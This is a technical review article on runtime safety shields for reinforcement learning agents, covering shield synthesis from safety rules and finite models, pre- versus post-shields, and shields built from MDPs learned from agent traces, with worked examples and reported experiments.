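# Runtime safety shields built from learned models of an environment

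## What a shield does and what it needs to know

In reinforcement learning, a shield is a program that restricts or replaces an agent's actions at runtime so that a stated safety requirement holds. To decide which actions to block, it needs a model of how the environment responds to them. Engineers wrote the models for the earliest shields by hand. For most environments nobody has such a model, so researchers have recently built shields with models learned from data. This makes shielding possible in many more settings but weakens the guarantee, because data can be thin or misleading.

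### The agent, the model and the safety requirement

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At every step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, called the reward. A policy is a rule for picking an action in each state, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Later rewards usually count for less in this sum than early ones.

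An agent that starts without knowledge of its environment has to try actions to find out what they do, and some of them do damage. Designers can punish accidents with a large negative reward, but the agent learns from it only after having an accident. Large penalties can also hinder learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a grid world in which an unshielded agent reached the best reward without large penalties for unsafe actions but failed to reach it with them. Even after training, an agent that acts on its best current knowledge can choose an unsafe action, according to the overview article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

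The usual mathematical description of such an environment is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state s and action a, a probability T(s, a, s′) for every possible next state s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A learned dynamics model is an estimate, made from recorded experience, of how the environment responds to actions. The simplest way to make this estimate is by counting. If action a in state s led to s′ 49 times out of 50, the estimate of T(s, a, s′) is 0.98.

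The standard algorithms for computing a shield need a finite number of states, but a real environment often has infinitely many, because positions, speeds and fill levels vary continuously. The shield is therefore computed from a finite abstraction, in which each state stands for a set of real ones and only what matters for safety is kept. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes an inflow valve and has to learn to do so with little energy, and the tank must neither overflow nor run dry. Their abstraction tracks the fill level and uses two bounds: between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 flow out. It omits the heater's energy use, which the agent is meant to reduce, because that does not affect safety. Such omissions can greatly reduce computation. In the Pac-Man and warehouse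 experiments of Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, the part of the model that mattered for safety was at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full model.

A safety requirement is a rule that something bad never happens. Any run that breaks it does so after finitely many steps, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. Examples are "the tank never overflows" and "once the valve opens, it stays open for three seconds". "The parcel arrives eventually" is not a safety requirement, because a late parcel could still arrive. Once the model has the extra memory that timing rules need, every safety requirement can be expressed as a set of unsafe states that the agent must not enter or, in the softer version, must enter only with a small probability.

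### A delivery robot

The calculations from here on use a small example. A robot carries parcels from Start to Goal. It can take a detour, which always works, or go to a ledge and cross there.

| State | Action | Next state | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | take the detour | Goal | 1 |
| Start | go to the Ledge | Ledge | 1 |
| Ledge | go back | Start | 1 |
| Ledge | cross | Goal | 0.98 |
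| Ledge | cross | Fallen | 0.02 |

After Goal, the next delivery begins at Start. Fallen is the only unsafe state. Suppose the ledge is the quicker route and the reward favours speed, so an agent without a shield learns to cross it. The 2% risk of falling on each crossing accumulates over repeated deliveries, though it may look tolerable for one parcel. The probability of at least one fall in 100 attempted crossings is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

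If the requirement is that the robot never enters Fallen, the shield must block crossing. It can leave every other action open, including the walk to the Ledge, because the robot can always turn back there. The incentive to deliver parcels has to come from the reward, not the shield, because a robot that shuttles between Start and the Ledge forever still meets the safety requirement.

### Before or after the agent's choice

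A shield can act before the agent chooses an action (a pre-shield) or after (a post-shield). A pre-shield takes the current state and returns the list of allowed actions, and the agent picks from that list. At the Ledge, the only allowed action is going back. A post-shield takes the current state and the action the agent proposes. It lets the action through if the model shows it to be safe, and otherwise executes a backup action. If the robot at the Ledge proposes to cross, the post-shield sends it back to Start.

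In both positions, the shield has to look further ahead than the next step. Once the water tank's valve opens, it must stay open for three seconds, and up to 6 litres can flow in during that time. The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues computed therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, although a tank holding 94 litres breaks no rule.

Pre-shields and post-shields are nearly interchangeable in terms of which actions they allow. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes how to convert between them. The actions that a post-shield would leave unchanged become the pre-shield's list of allowed actions. Converting a pre-shield into a post-shield also requires a rule for choosing the backup action. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes two such rules, replacement, which substitutes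 some action from the safe set, and projection, which substitutes the safe action closest to the one proposed. Projection makes sense when the distance between actions can be measured, as with steering angles. The survey calls pre-shielding "action masking".

Pre-shields and post-shields affect training differently. A pre-shield leaves the final decision to the agent. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) uses one because it gives the agent the most freedom to explore. With a pre-shield, the learning algorithm must accept a list of forbidden actions as input. Several popular algorithms have versions that do, but others can be awkward to adapt. A post-shield works with any agent, even one that has finished training and follows a fixed policy.

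A post-shield can make it unclear which action earned the reward. Suppose the robot proposes to cross and the shield sends it back to Start instead. The trainer can punish the proposed crossing, in which case the agent gradually learns to avoid it, or credit the crossing with the reward for going back, in which case the agent may keep proposing it indefinitely. Alshiekh and colleagues describe both options and conclude that the shield has to stay on after training either way, since neither guarantees a final policy free of unsafe actions. They also let the agent rank several actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. In one of their grid worlds, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no punishment for the blocked ones found the best path.

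Both kinds of shield use only states and actions, so neither needs to inspect how the agent chooses an action. The agent may be a lookup table or a large neural network. Much of the method's appeal is that nobody has to verify the network.

### From traffic lights to learned models

Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, devised shields for reactive systems, which are hardware or software that respond to a continuous stream of inputs. In their example, a controller runs the traffic lights where a farm road crosses a highway. The shield intervenes only if both roads would get a green light, so it cannot keep both lights red permanently. Alshiekh and colleagues brought the idea into reinforcement learning in 2017. Jansen and colleagues, in work first circulated in 2018 and presented in 2020, replaced the absolute ban on harm with an accepted risk. They took the map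 as given but learned from observation how the other agents on it move. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) went further by updating transition estimates during operation and rebuilding a finite abstraction at intervals. He, León and Belardinelli (2021), in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, replaced the handmade model with a latent world model, a neural network that compresses observations into internal states and predicts how these change. In 2022 Tappler and colleagues learned an MDP from the agent's own records without knowing in advance which transitions exist. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) likewise inferred the model by automata learning, which builds a finite-state machine from observed sequences. Most recently, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe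 Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the designer knows all the states and possible transitions, and they estimate only the probabilities while the agent trains.

### Unsafe permissions and over-blocking

An unsafe permission occurs when a shield allows an action that breaks the safety requirement in the real environment. A shield over-blocks when it forbids an action that would meet the requirement there. Both errors therefore depend on the requirement as well as the environment. The true risk of a fall in the crossing is 2%, so blocking it is correct if the robot must never fall, but is an error if the owner accepts a 5% risk of a fall at each decision.

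The water tank can produce both errors. If the real inflow reaches 3 litres a second, one more than the abstraction allows for, the shield still lets the agent open the valve at 93 litres. Up to 9 litres then come in before the valve can close again, and the tank can overflow. The other error can occur even if the bounds are right. If at least 1 litre a second always flows out in this particular building, opening the valve at 96 litres would bring the level to 99 at most. The shield forbids it because the abstraction allows for an outflow of zero. A shield can therefore over-block even when its model is true, if the model is too loose.

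Proofs about shields have the same limits. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield keeps every run safe in every environment that behaves as the abstraction describes. No calculation on the abstraction can show whether a given tank behaves that way. Their construction treats the shield's task as a game against the environment, and any move by the environment that the abstraction excludes counts as a win for the shield. In the tank game, all such moves lead to one "paradise" state, where the shield has nothing left to prevent and blocks no action. The guarantee therefore lapses as soon as the environment departs from the model. Their proof that the shield interferes as little as possible is also conditional. Each blocked action could lead to harm in some environment consistent with the abstraction, but the real environment need not be that one.

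How closely a model must fit the environment depends on the requirement. If the requirement is an absolute ban on harm, the model must include every transition that can occur, but its probabilities need not be accurate. A model of the robot in which crossing sometimes ends in Fallen yields the right shield whether it puts the chance at 2% or 20%. If the requirement accepts some risk, the probabilities matter too. With a limit of 5% per decision, a shield that estimates the chance at 20% would block crossing even if the true chance were 2%. The shield also has to recognise which state it is in. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that a shield can keep an agent out of any state marked as a collision but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

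When the model does fit the environment, shields have performed as the theory predicts. In Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, where the abstractions were exact and each shield took 2 seconds or less to compute, only unshielded agents accumulated negative rewards. In their driving task, the shielded car never crashed. But the conditions were favorable. In a submarine game from the same experiments, the agent received only the screen image, while the shield took its inputs directly from the simulator.

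A learned model starts without these advantages. Suppose the robot's log contains 20 crossings. The probability that none of them ended in a fall is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, and in that case plain counting estimates the risk of crossing as zero. The shield then allows the crossing, and the mistake may go unnoticed until the robot breaks. Unnecessary blocking can be harder to notice, because a blocked action produces no new data. He and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an untrained network happens to label every state unsafe. The shield then keeps the agent from exploring, so the network never gets the experience that would correct its labels.

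## Computing a shield from a safety rule and a finite model

The classical method computes a shield from a safety rule and a finite model, and it allows no risk. It turns the rule into a small state machine that detects violations, combines this machine with the model, and solves the result as a game in which the environment is the agent's opponent. Alshiekh and colleagues developed this method for reinforcement learning agents, with the water tank as their running example.

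### Writing the rule and detecting violations

A program can only process a completely precise rule, so designers write the rule in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about sequences of events. A formula combines simple facts, such as "the valve is open", using *and*, *or*, *not* and operators that refer to time. In the university lecture *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, Alechina and Logan build the safety part of LTL from two time operators, X ("at the next step") and G ("now and at every later step"). They leave out F ("eventually") because a rule such as "the parcel arrives eventually" is not a safety requirement. They also allow *not* only in front of simple facts, because "not always not" would otherwise express "eventually".

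The delivery robot's rule is G ¬fallen, where ¬ means "not": at every step, the robot has not fallen. The water tank needs four clauses, in which ∧ means "and" and the arrow means "if … then":

- G (level > 0)
- G (level < 100)
- G ((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
- G ((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

Under the first two clauses, the tank must not run dry or overflow. Frequent switching wears out the valve, so under the third clause it must stay closed for at least three one-second steps whenever it closes, and under the fourth it must stay open for at least as long whenever it opens.

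A translation program can turn any formula of this kind into a safety automaton, a finite-state machine that reads a run step by step and moves to an error state as soon as a step breaks the rule. For the robot, two states are enough, "no fall so far" and "error". The tank's automaton needs more states because the water level alone does not show whether the valve may switch. Its states have to record whether the valve is open or closed, and whether it has been that way for one second, two seconds or at least three.

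The agent also needs this memory. At 50 litres it is sometimes allowed to close the valve and sometimes not, and without the automaton's state the difference would look random to the agent. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the agent observe the shield's state along with the environment's.

### Solving the game

The next step pairs every state of the model with every state of the automaton. A pair such as "40 litres, valve open for one second" contains all the information needed to check the rule. A pair is unsafe if its automaton state is the error state, so obeying a timing rule means avoiding these pairs.

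If the model is an MDP, the procedure then discards its probabilities. For each action, it considers every next state with nonzero probability and assumes the worst one will occur, however unlikely. This can be far too cautious, but *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* justifies it on the grounds that there may not be enough data to estimate the probabilities.

The agent wins the game if no unsafe state ever occurs. The winning region is the set of states from which it can win whatever the environment picks. A short algorithm finds it:

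1. Put all safe states into a set W.
2. Delete every state from W in which each action has at least one possible successor outside W.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round deletes nothing.
4. In each remaining state, allow exactly the actions whose possible successors all lie in W.

The algorithm must stop, because W is finite and every round except the last removes at least one element. The final W is a fixed point, meaning that another round would leave it unchanged.

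For the delivery robot, W initially contains Start, Ledge and Goal. At Ledge, crossing can end in Fallen, which is outside W, but going back leads only to Start, so Ledge stays in W. Both actions at Start lead to states in W, and Goal leads to Start. The first round deletes nothing, so the winning region is all three states. In step 4, Start keeps both actions and Ledge keeps only "go back".

A small change to the example shows why the algorithm works in rounds. Suppose a gate locks behind the robot when it reaches the Ledge, so that crossing is the only action left there. The first round then deletes the Ledge. Start stays in W because the robot can take the detour, but the shield has to block the walk to the Ledge, one step before the dangerous action. If the detour is closed too, the second round deletes Start and the third deletes Goal. W is then empty, so no shield can enforce this rule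 in this model, and the designer has to weaken the rule or change the route.

### The water tank

Depending on inflow and outflow, the tank's level rises by 0 to 2 litres a second while the valve is open and falls by 0 to 1 litre a second while it is closed. The combined game has 602 states, including one state for all violations and the paradise state, which is for moves that the abstraction excludes.

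The algorithm deletes states by working backwards from the overflow. A valve that has been open for two seconds must stay open for a third, in which 2 litres can come in, so the algorithm deletes states with such a valve and a level above 97 litres. For a valve that has been open for one second, the limit is 95 litres. The state with a closed valve at 94 litres remains in the winning region because the valve can stay closed. But opening it could bring the level to 96 litres after one second, a state the algorithm has deleted, so the limit for opening the valve is 93 litres.

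The lower limit arises the same way. Closing the valve commits the agent to keeping it closed for three seconds, during which up to 3 litres can flow out, so the shield forbids closing it below 4 litres.

Alshiekh and colleagues computed shields for the tank and for three other kinds of task:

| Task | Rule | Time to compute the shield | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 grid world | Do not hit walls or stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row | 2 s | Shielded agents tended to learn faster |
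| 15×9 grid world | Do not hit walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 s | Shielded agents tended to learn faster |
| Driving around a block | Do not hit walls | 2 s | The shielded car learned faster; the unshielded one still crashed at the end |
| Submarine game | Surface before the oxygen runs out; do not surface with enough oxygen and no rescued divers | – | No change in performance |
| Water tank | The four clauses above | Under 1 s | All agents found an optimal policy, the shielded ones much sooner |

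These shields were quick to compute because their models left out almost all the detail of the environment. The driving scene measured 480 by 480 pixels, but the shield's only input was which sides of the car had a wall less than 60 pixels away. In the grid worlds, the shielded agent learned faster partly because it updated its estimates for two to four actions at once whenever it proposed an unsafe one. The unshielded agent did not get these extra updates, so comparing the two does not isolate the benefit of avoiding accidents.

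*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a later test in a harsher environment, where a drone had to deliver packages while the shield assumed that a second drone was trying to hit it. Over five training runs, the shielded agent never had a collision and learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed. The unshielded agent had many collisions before it learned to avoid them and earned a similar reward.

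### Two guarantees at zero risk

According to Heck and colleagues, a perfect shield would make every policy safe and leave every policy that is already safe unchanged. Within the model, the shield from the fixed-point algorithm does both.

The run never reaches an unsafe state because it starts in W and every action allowed in W keeps it there, whatever the environment does. Every state in W has at least one allowed action, so the shield never runs out of actions to allow.

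The shield does not interfere needlessly. It blocks an action only if the action has a possible successor outside W, from which the environment can force a violation. A policy that would take a blocked action is therefore already unsafe. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) state in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* that the shield disables an action exactly when allowing it would make safety impossible to guarantee.

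Both arguments depend only on the current state. An agent can switch from one safe policy to another and still stay in W, so the shield's decisions need not depend on what the agent did earlier or would have done in other states. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) cites the underlying classical result that the most permissive winning strategy of such a game is unique and needs no memory beyond the game's current state. If the accepted risk is above zero, choices in different states are no longer independent, because their combined risk must stay below one limit. Heck and colleagues prove that for some models no shield then offers both guarantees.

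### Behaviour outside the model

Both proofs hold only while the environment keeps to the model, since any other move counts as a win for the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues wrote this exception into the definition of a safe state. Let Q be the states of the rule's automaton and F those without a violation. Let Q_M be the states of the abstraction and F_M those that the environment can reach without contradicting it. The safe states of the game are then

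(F × Q_M) ∪ (Q × (Q_M \ F_M)).

The first part contains the pairs in which the rule still holds. The second contains all pairs in which the environment has behaved in a way the abstraction does not allow, whether or not the rule still holds.

Alechina and Logan call including the second part a "debatable choice". Counting moves outside the model as losses instead would usually leave no shield, because the environment in the game may make any move at any time and could win from any state by making a single move outside the model, if one exists there. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that a shield only has to work in environments that fit its abstraction.

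That is a reasonable way to set up the calculation, but it doesn't specify what to do when the real environment departs from the model. Reaching the paradise state proves that the abstraction is wrong, so a designer can use it to trigger an alarm or an emergency stop. Such a stop comes with no guarantee of safety and may come too late. For example, if the floor gives way at Start, where the model contains no risk of falling, the error becomes apparent only when the agent falls.

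### What synthesis costs

The time needed to solve the game grows linearly with its number of transitions, according to *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023), but the game can become enormous.

The rule contributes to this. Alechina and Logan note that, in the worst case, the automaton's size is double exponential in the formula's length n, growing like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. The automata for rules as short as the tank's stay far below that limit.

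The number of variables in the model is usually the greater problem. Suppose the delivery robot moves on a map with 100 cells. If the shield must also keep it from colliding with a second robot, the model needs a state for each pair of positions, or 10,000 states. With four robots it needs 100 million, and including speeds or battery levels would multiply that number. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, say that shield computation "scales exponentially in the number of variables", so they build shields from smaller parts. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that the best approaches handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may need far more.

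Rules about motion require even more computation if the model records only positions. A car one metre from a wall is safe if it is parked but will crash if it is moving fast. To calculate speed, the shield must compare two successive positions, and to calculate acceleration it needs three. Cano and colleagues show that computing a shield for a rule that depends on k past states takes time proportional to |S|^(k+1) · |A|, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. On a map with 400 cells, a limit on acceleration (k = 2) means 64 million sequences for each action.

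Their remedy is to solve the rules in order. The algorithm first finds the positions from which the car can avoid the wall, then adds the speed limit for these positions only, then the acceleration limit, and so on. In one test on a 20×20 grid with five such limits, this took 2.5 seconds and 131 megabytes of memory, compared with 53 seconds and 4,661 megabytes for the standard construction. The gain depends on how much the early rules eliminate. On a 540×120 grid where they removed about 90% of the candidates, the new method finished in 24 seconds, while the standard construction exceeded the 60-second limit. With a faster car and looser limits on the same grid, the early rules removed nothing, and every method exceeded the time limit.

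### What current tools accept

Until recently, anyone who wanted to use a computed shield in training had to connect the two by hand. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) present tempestpy, a Python library that makes this connection, in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. The library builds on their program Tempest, which they believe is the only available tool that computes shields for probabilistic environments. It works with Gymnasium, the interface many training programs use to communicate with an environment.

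The user supplies four things. The first is a model in the language of PRISM, an established program for analysing probabilistic systems. In this language, the risky action at the Ledge takes one line:

`[cross] place=ledge -> 0.98:(place'=goal) + 0.02:(place'=fallen);`

The model can be an MDP or a game with several players, in which the tool assumes that everyone outside the shielded group plays against the group. The user also states the safety property, for example "reach an unsafe state within 15 steps", and a threshold for its probability. A translation function maps the agent's current observation to a state of the model. An error in this function can make the shield look up the wrong state, even if the model is flawless.

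Before training begins, tempestpy calculates the risk of every action in every state, which is the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows actions whose risk does not exceed the threshold, and a threshold of zero gives the absolute ban described above. If no action qualifies, a pre-shield allows those with the lowest risk, so the agent can still act even though the risk exceeds the threshold.

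Pranger and Könighofer tested the zero threshold in a small grid world with a patrolling adversary. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the adversary. The unshielded agent earned little reward throughout training, and the adversary repeatedly caught it. The tool currently works only for small worlds because it lists every state individually, which the two researchers name as its main limitation.

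They regard the model as the main remaining obstacle for users. The library writes the PRISM file automatically for their own grid worlds, because the same code defines the environment. A robot in a real building has no such code, so users need another source for the probabilities in the line for the Ledge, 0.98 and 0.02, and even for the list of places where the robot might end up.

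## Learning a finite model from an agent's experience

An agent's records can supply both the probabilities and the list of places. Each run produces a trace, a sequence of observations and actions such as "start, go to the ledge, edge, cross, goal". With enough traces, a builder can estimate an MDP and compute a shield from it. The difficulty depends mainly on whether each observation identifies the state.

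### Counting transitions between known states

If the robot's exact location is always known, the builder can learn the model just by counting transitions, with confidence intervals to account for sampling error. Brorholt and colleagues work in this setting.

Counting treats every state separately, so a fall from one ledge doesn't change the estimate for an identical ledge in the next corridor. The robot may have to fall there too to learn the risk. Counting also misleads when different states look alike. If the robot's only sensor reports "start", "floor", "edge", "goal" or "fallen", a sound ledge and a crumbling one both produce "edge", and counting by observation combines them into one estimate.

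### Merging histories with similar futures

A learner can use the robot's history to distinguish places that look the same to the robot. "Edge" after a left turn and "edge" after a right turn may be different ledges, and if one is more dangerous, more falls will follow the history that leads to it. State-merging algorithms therefore start by giving every history its own state, then merge states whose histories have similar futures.

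*Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2012) introduced IOAlergia, an algorithm that learns a deterministic labelled MDP. Each state is labelled with an observation, and the current state, the action and the next observation together determine the next state. The next observation can still be random. Crossing, for example, can lead to "goal" or "fallen", but one action in one state cannot lead to two different states that are both labelled "fallen". A shield that knows the starting state can therefore always work out the current state from the actions and observations so far.

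The algorithm has four steps:

1. Arrange the traces in a tree. Traces that begin in the same way share a branch until they differ, and each branch records how many traces pass through it.
2. Accept the root as the first state. Then compare the next node in the tree with the states accepted so far.
3. If the node is compatible with an accepted state, merge the two, including everything below them. Otherwise, accept the node as a new state. Repeat until no nodes remain.
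4. Turn the counts into probabilities.

Merging a node into one of its ancestors creates a loop, which lets a finite model describe runs of any length.

Two nodes are compatible if they have the same label, if each action leads to each observation with similar frequency, and if the same holds for all their successors. Suppose the agent took an action n₁ times at one node and n₂ times at the other, and a certain observation followed f₁ and f₂ times. The frequencies count as similar if

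|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < (√(1/n₁) + √(1/n₂)) · √(½ ln(2/ε)).

The right-hand side comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability. ε bounds the probability of wrongly keeping two equivalent nodes apart. A smaller ε widens the margin and produces a smaller model. Mao and colleagues try many values of ε and keep the model that best balances fit and size.

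The opposite mistake, merging nodes that behave differently, can be worse for a shield, and ε does not bound its probability. The test merges two nodes unless the data show a difference, and it passes automatically for any action on which either node has no data. With ε = 0.05 and equal numbers of crossings, the test needs about 18,400 crossings of each ledge to distinguish an observed risk of 2% from zero.

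### Two wrong merges

Suppose the robot works in a building with two ledges and two ramps. The sensor reports "edge" at both ledges and "ramp" at both ramps, and every trace ends after one crossing. Assume the frequencies in the log match the true risks.

| Place | Crossings | Falls | Estimated risk if kept apart | Estimated risk after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front ledge | 90 | 0 | 0% | 2% |
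| Back ledge | 10 | 2 | 20% | 2% |
| Front ramp | 10 | 0 | 0% | 18% |
| Back ramp | 90 | 18 | 20% | 18% |

In both pairs the frequencies differ by 0.20, but the margin for 90 and 10 crossings at ε = 0.05 is about 0.57. IOAlergia therefore merges the two ledges and also merges the two ramps. If the owner accepts a 5% risk per decision, the resulting shield lets the robot cross the back ledge, where one crossing in five ends in a fall. It also forbids the front ramp, which is safe.

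More data would separate the places. If the proportions stayed the same, each pair would need about 820 crossings, but by then the robot would have fallen from the back ledge about 16 times.

Under an absolute ban on falling, merging causes different errors. Merging adds counts together and never deletes a transition, so a fall that is in the log stays in the model. The shield would block all four crossings, two of them needlessly. A wrong merge can still make an untried action look safe. Suppose the building had a third ledge that the robot had never crossed. If the log did not include the back ledge, the test could merge the third ledge with the front one, and the model would then show no risk on the third ledge.

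### What the observations leave out

Even unlimited data cannot correct a model if the observations omit something important. Mao and colleagues state that IOAlergia's model converges to the true one as the number of traces grows, provided that a deterministic labelled MDP generated them. They tested the algorithm on a simulated slot machine where the player chooses which of three reels to spin. For one version with 1,727 states, it learned a model with the right number of states from 72,250 traces.

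In a variant, the middle reel had two "bar" symbols that looked identical but affected the other reels differently. With bars on the first two reels, the chance of a third was 5% or 30%, depending on which of the two symbols the middle reel showed. The learned models estimated it at 3% to 7% and never distinguished the two symbols. If three bars had represented an accident, a shield built from these models would have missed the 30% risk.

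Adding detail to the observations spreads the same traces over more states, which leaves less data about each state. Choosing which details to keep requires some knowledge of the danger before learning starts.

### A shield that improves during training

Tappler and colleagues applied IOAlergia to grid worlds with pits and slippery tiles, on which an agent may slide in a direction it did not choose. The agent observes its coordinates, but the shield's model uses only the terrain of the current tile and the directions of any neighbouring pits, such as "terrain c, pit to the right". Experience from one tile can therefore carry over to others with the same surroundings.

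Training alternates between exploring and rebuilding the shield:

1. The agent explores for 1,000 episodes of at most 200 steps each. The first shield allows every action.
2. A program removes the rewards from the traces and replaces the coordinates with the safety-relevant observations.
3. IOAlergia learns a new MDP from all traces collected so far.
4. For every action in this MDP, the shield program Tempest computes the highest probability of avoiding a pit over the next two steps. The new shield blocks an action if this probability is below 95% of the value for the best action available.
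5. The agent continues with the new shield.

The model may contain no data for some actions. During training, Tappler and colleagues assume that such actions leave the model's state unchanged, because otherwise the agent could not explore. For permanent use after training, they propose treating these actions as violations.

They ran 30 of these rounds in each of 24 worlds (three layouts in eight sizes) and repeated every experiment 30 times. The baseline was the same learning agent without a shield. It earned 100 points for reaching the goal, and lost 100 for falling into a pit and half a point for each step.

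The shield helped most in large worlds. In the "zigzag" layout, where the direct route passes close to pits, shielded and unshielded agents performed almost identically in the three smallest worlds. In the fourth, the shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and the unshielded agents took about twice as long. In the two largest, the unshielded agents did not reach the goal consistently even after 30,000 episodes. The "walls" layout showed a similar pattern. In its largest world, the shielded agents consistently reached the goal in all 30 repetitions after about 18,000 episodes, while the unshielded agents had not done so by the end. Agents fell less often as their returns improved.

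In the "slippery shortcuts" layout, the shield barely changed returns or falls at any size. Tappler and colleagues suggest that the pits were farther from the best routes, so the agents found safe paths without help. In the smallest "walls" worlds, the learned model had slightly more states than the world had tiles, so it wasn't a useful simplification. Without coordinates, many tiles look alike, and IOAlergia has to add states to track the histories that lead to them.

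The results in the zigzag worlds also varied more with the shield than without it. In the largest world, the number of falls at the end of training still differed widely between repetitions, possibly because some learned models missed information relevant to safety.

In these experiments, the method reduced accidents over a long training run, but Tappler and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot enforce absolute safety. The shielded agents consistently fell into pits at the start, because the model can only learn about falls from traces that contain them. This makes the method useful in a simulator but less so for a robot that breaks the first time it falls. The method also starts with more knowledge than the word "unknown" suggests. The observations already show where the neighbouring pits are, so the method mostly has to learn how the agent slips.

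### Learning without probabilities

Waga and colleagues' *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* also merges histories during training, but the resulting model has no probabilities. The model treats chance as a move by the environment, as in the water tank game, so the agent's and the environment's moves together determine the result.

The log must therefore record the environment's moves. If crossing a ledge sometimes ends in a fall, the log has to include the cause, such as a gust of wind. Waga and colleagues removed all randomness from their test environments except what the shield could observe as environment moves.

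The starting point was RPNI, an algorithm that merges two states whenever the merge is consistent with the log of the agent's experience. Early in training, the log is short and rules out few merges, so RPNI tends to merge safe states with dangerous ones. The shield then blocks exploration that the agent needs.

Waga and colleagues therefore demand positive evidence. Two states may merge only if the log contains the same sequence of actions and results from both, and this sequence must be longer than a threshold called MinDepth. They set MinDepth to roughly

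(maximum episode length − average episode length) / average episode length,

with an upper limit of 5. If episodes can last 200 steps but end after 50 on average, MinDepth is 3. When the average reaches 160, it drops to 0.25, so merging becomes easier as the agent survives longer. In the log of ledges and ramps, where every trace ends one step after the critical observation, a threshold of 1 would have prevented both wrong merges. It would also have prevented correct ones. Like Tappler and colleagues during training, they let the agent try actions for which the model has no data.

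The experiments compared dynamic shielding with unshielded training and with safe padding, a method that learns an MDP using each observation as a state and blocks actions that lead too close to danger. On all seven benchmarks, with 30 runs each, dynamic shielding had the lowest average number of training episodes with undesired behaviour. In a car-racing game, it reduced this number by about 77% compared with unshielded training and about 70% compared with safe padding. In a small grid with a second, randomly moving robot, it reduced the number by only about 20% compared with unshielded training, from 6,996 episodes to 5,623.

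The comparison with safe padding suggests that merging has an advantage over counting, because it applies what was learned from a bad experience to similar situations. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of merging, because safe padding classifies a state as safe only if every action there is harmless. This rule often leaves no safe action to choose, and the agent then explores as if it had no shield.

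Fewer accidents in training usually went along with better final controllers. In a taxi task, 100% of test episodes were free of undesired behaviour after dynamic shielding, compared with 57% after unshielded training. Two benchmarks went the other way:

| Benchmark | Measure | Unshielded | Safe padding | Dynamic shielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a second robot | Test episodes without undesired behaviour | 80% | 85% | 73% |
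| Grid with a second robot | Mean reward | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Robot on a sidewalk | Test episodes without undesired behaviour | 93% | 89% | 89% |
| Robot on a sidewalk | Mean reward | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

Waga and colleagues think the shield probably blocked useful actions because the model had generalised by grouping them with harmful ones. MinDepth did not fully prevent this over-blocking. Learning the model and rebuilding the shield also lengthened training by up to two and a half hours.

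### Better merges and learned states

A builder can prevent some wrong merges by supplying extra knowledge. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (2025) makes this easier in AALpy, the library that Tappler and colleagues used for IOAlergia, by letting users add their own compatibility rules to the statistical test. In a car alarm example, the number of lock and door actions so far determines whether the car is locked and whether its door is open. The added rule forbids merging histories that leave the car in different physical states. For the delivery robot, a similar rule could use the turns it has taken to stop the learner from merging the two ledges, however few crossings the log contains.

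Another option is to collect more data where the model is uncertain. *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2019) uses almost the same statistical test as IOAlergia but actively queries the system. It sends transitions that remain uncertain to a special state labelled "chaos", which a cautious shield could treat as unsafe. However, a physical robot would have to cross a ledge to learn what happens there. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) points out that this kind of learning needs a live system rather than a fixed log. It also cites a recent research agenda in which PAC guarantees for learning quantitative automata are still an open problem. Unlike convergence with unlimited data, such a guarantee would give a builder the number of traces that is enough for a stated accuracy and confidence.

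The guarantees are stronger when the designer supplies the states. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves safety for a shield whose probabilities come from data, but it takes the mapping from real states to abstract ones as given, so the proof doesn't address how to decide which histories to treat as the same state.

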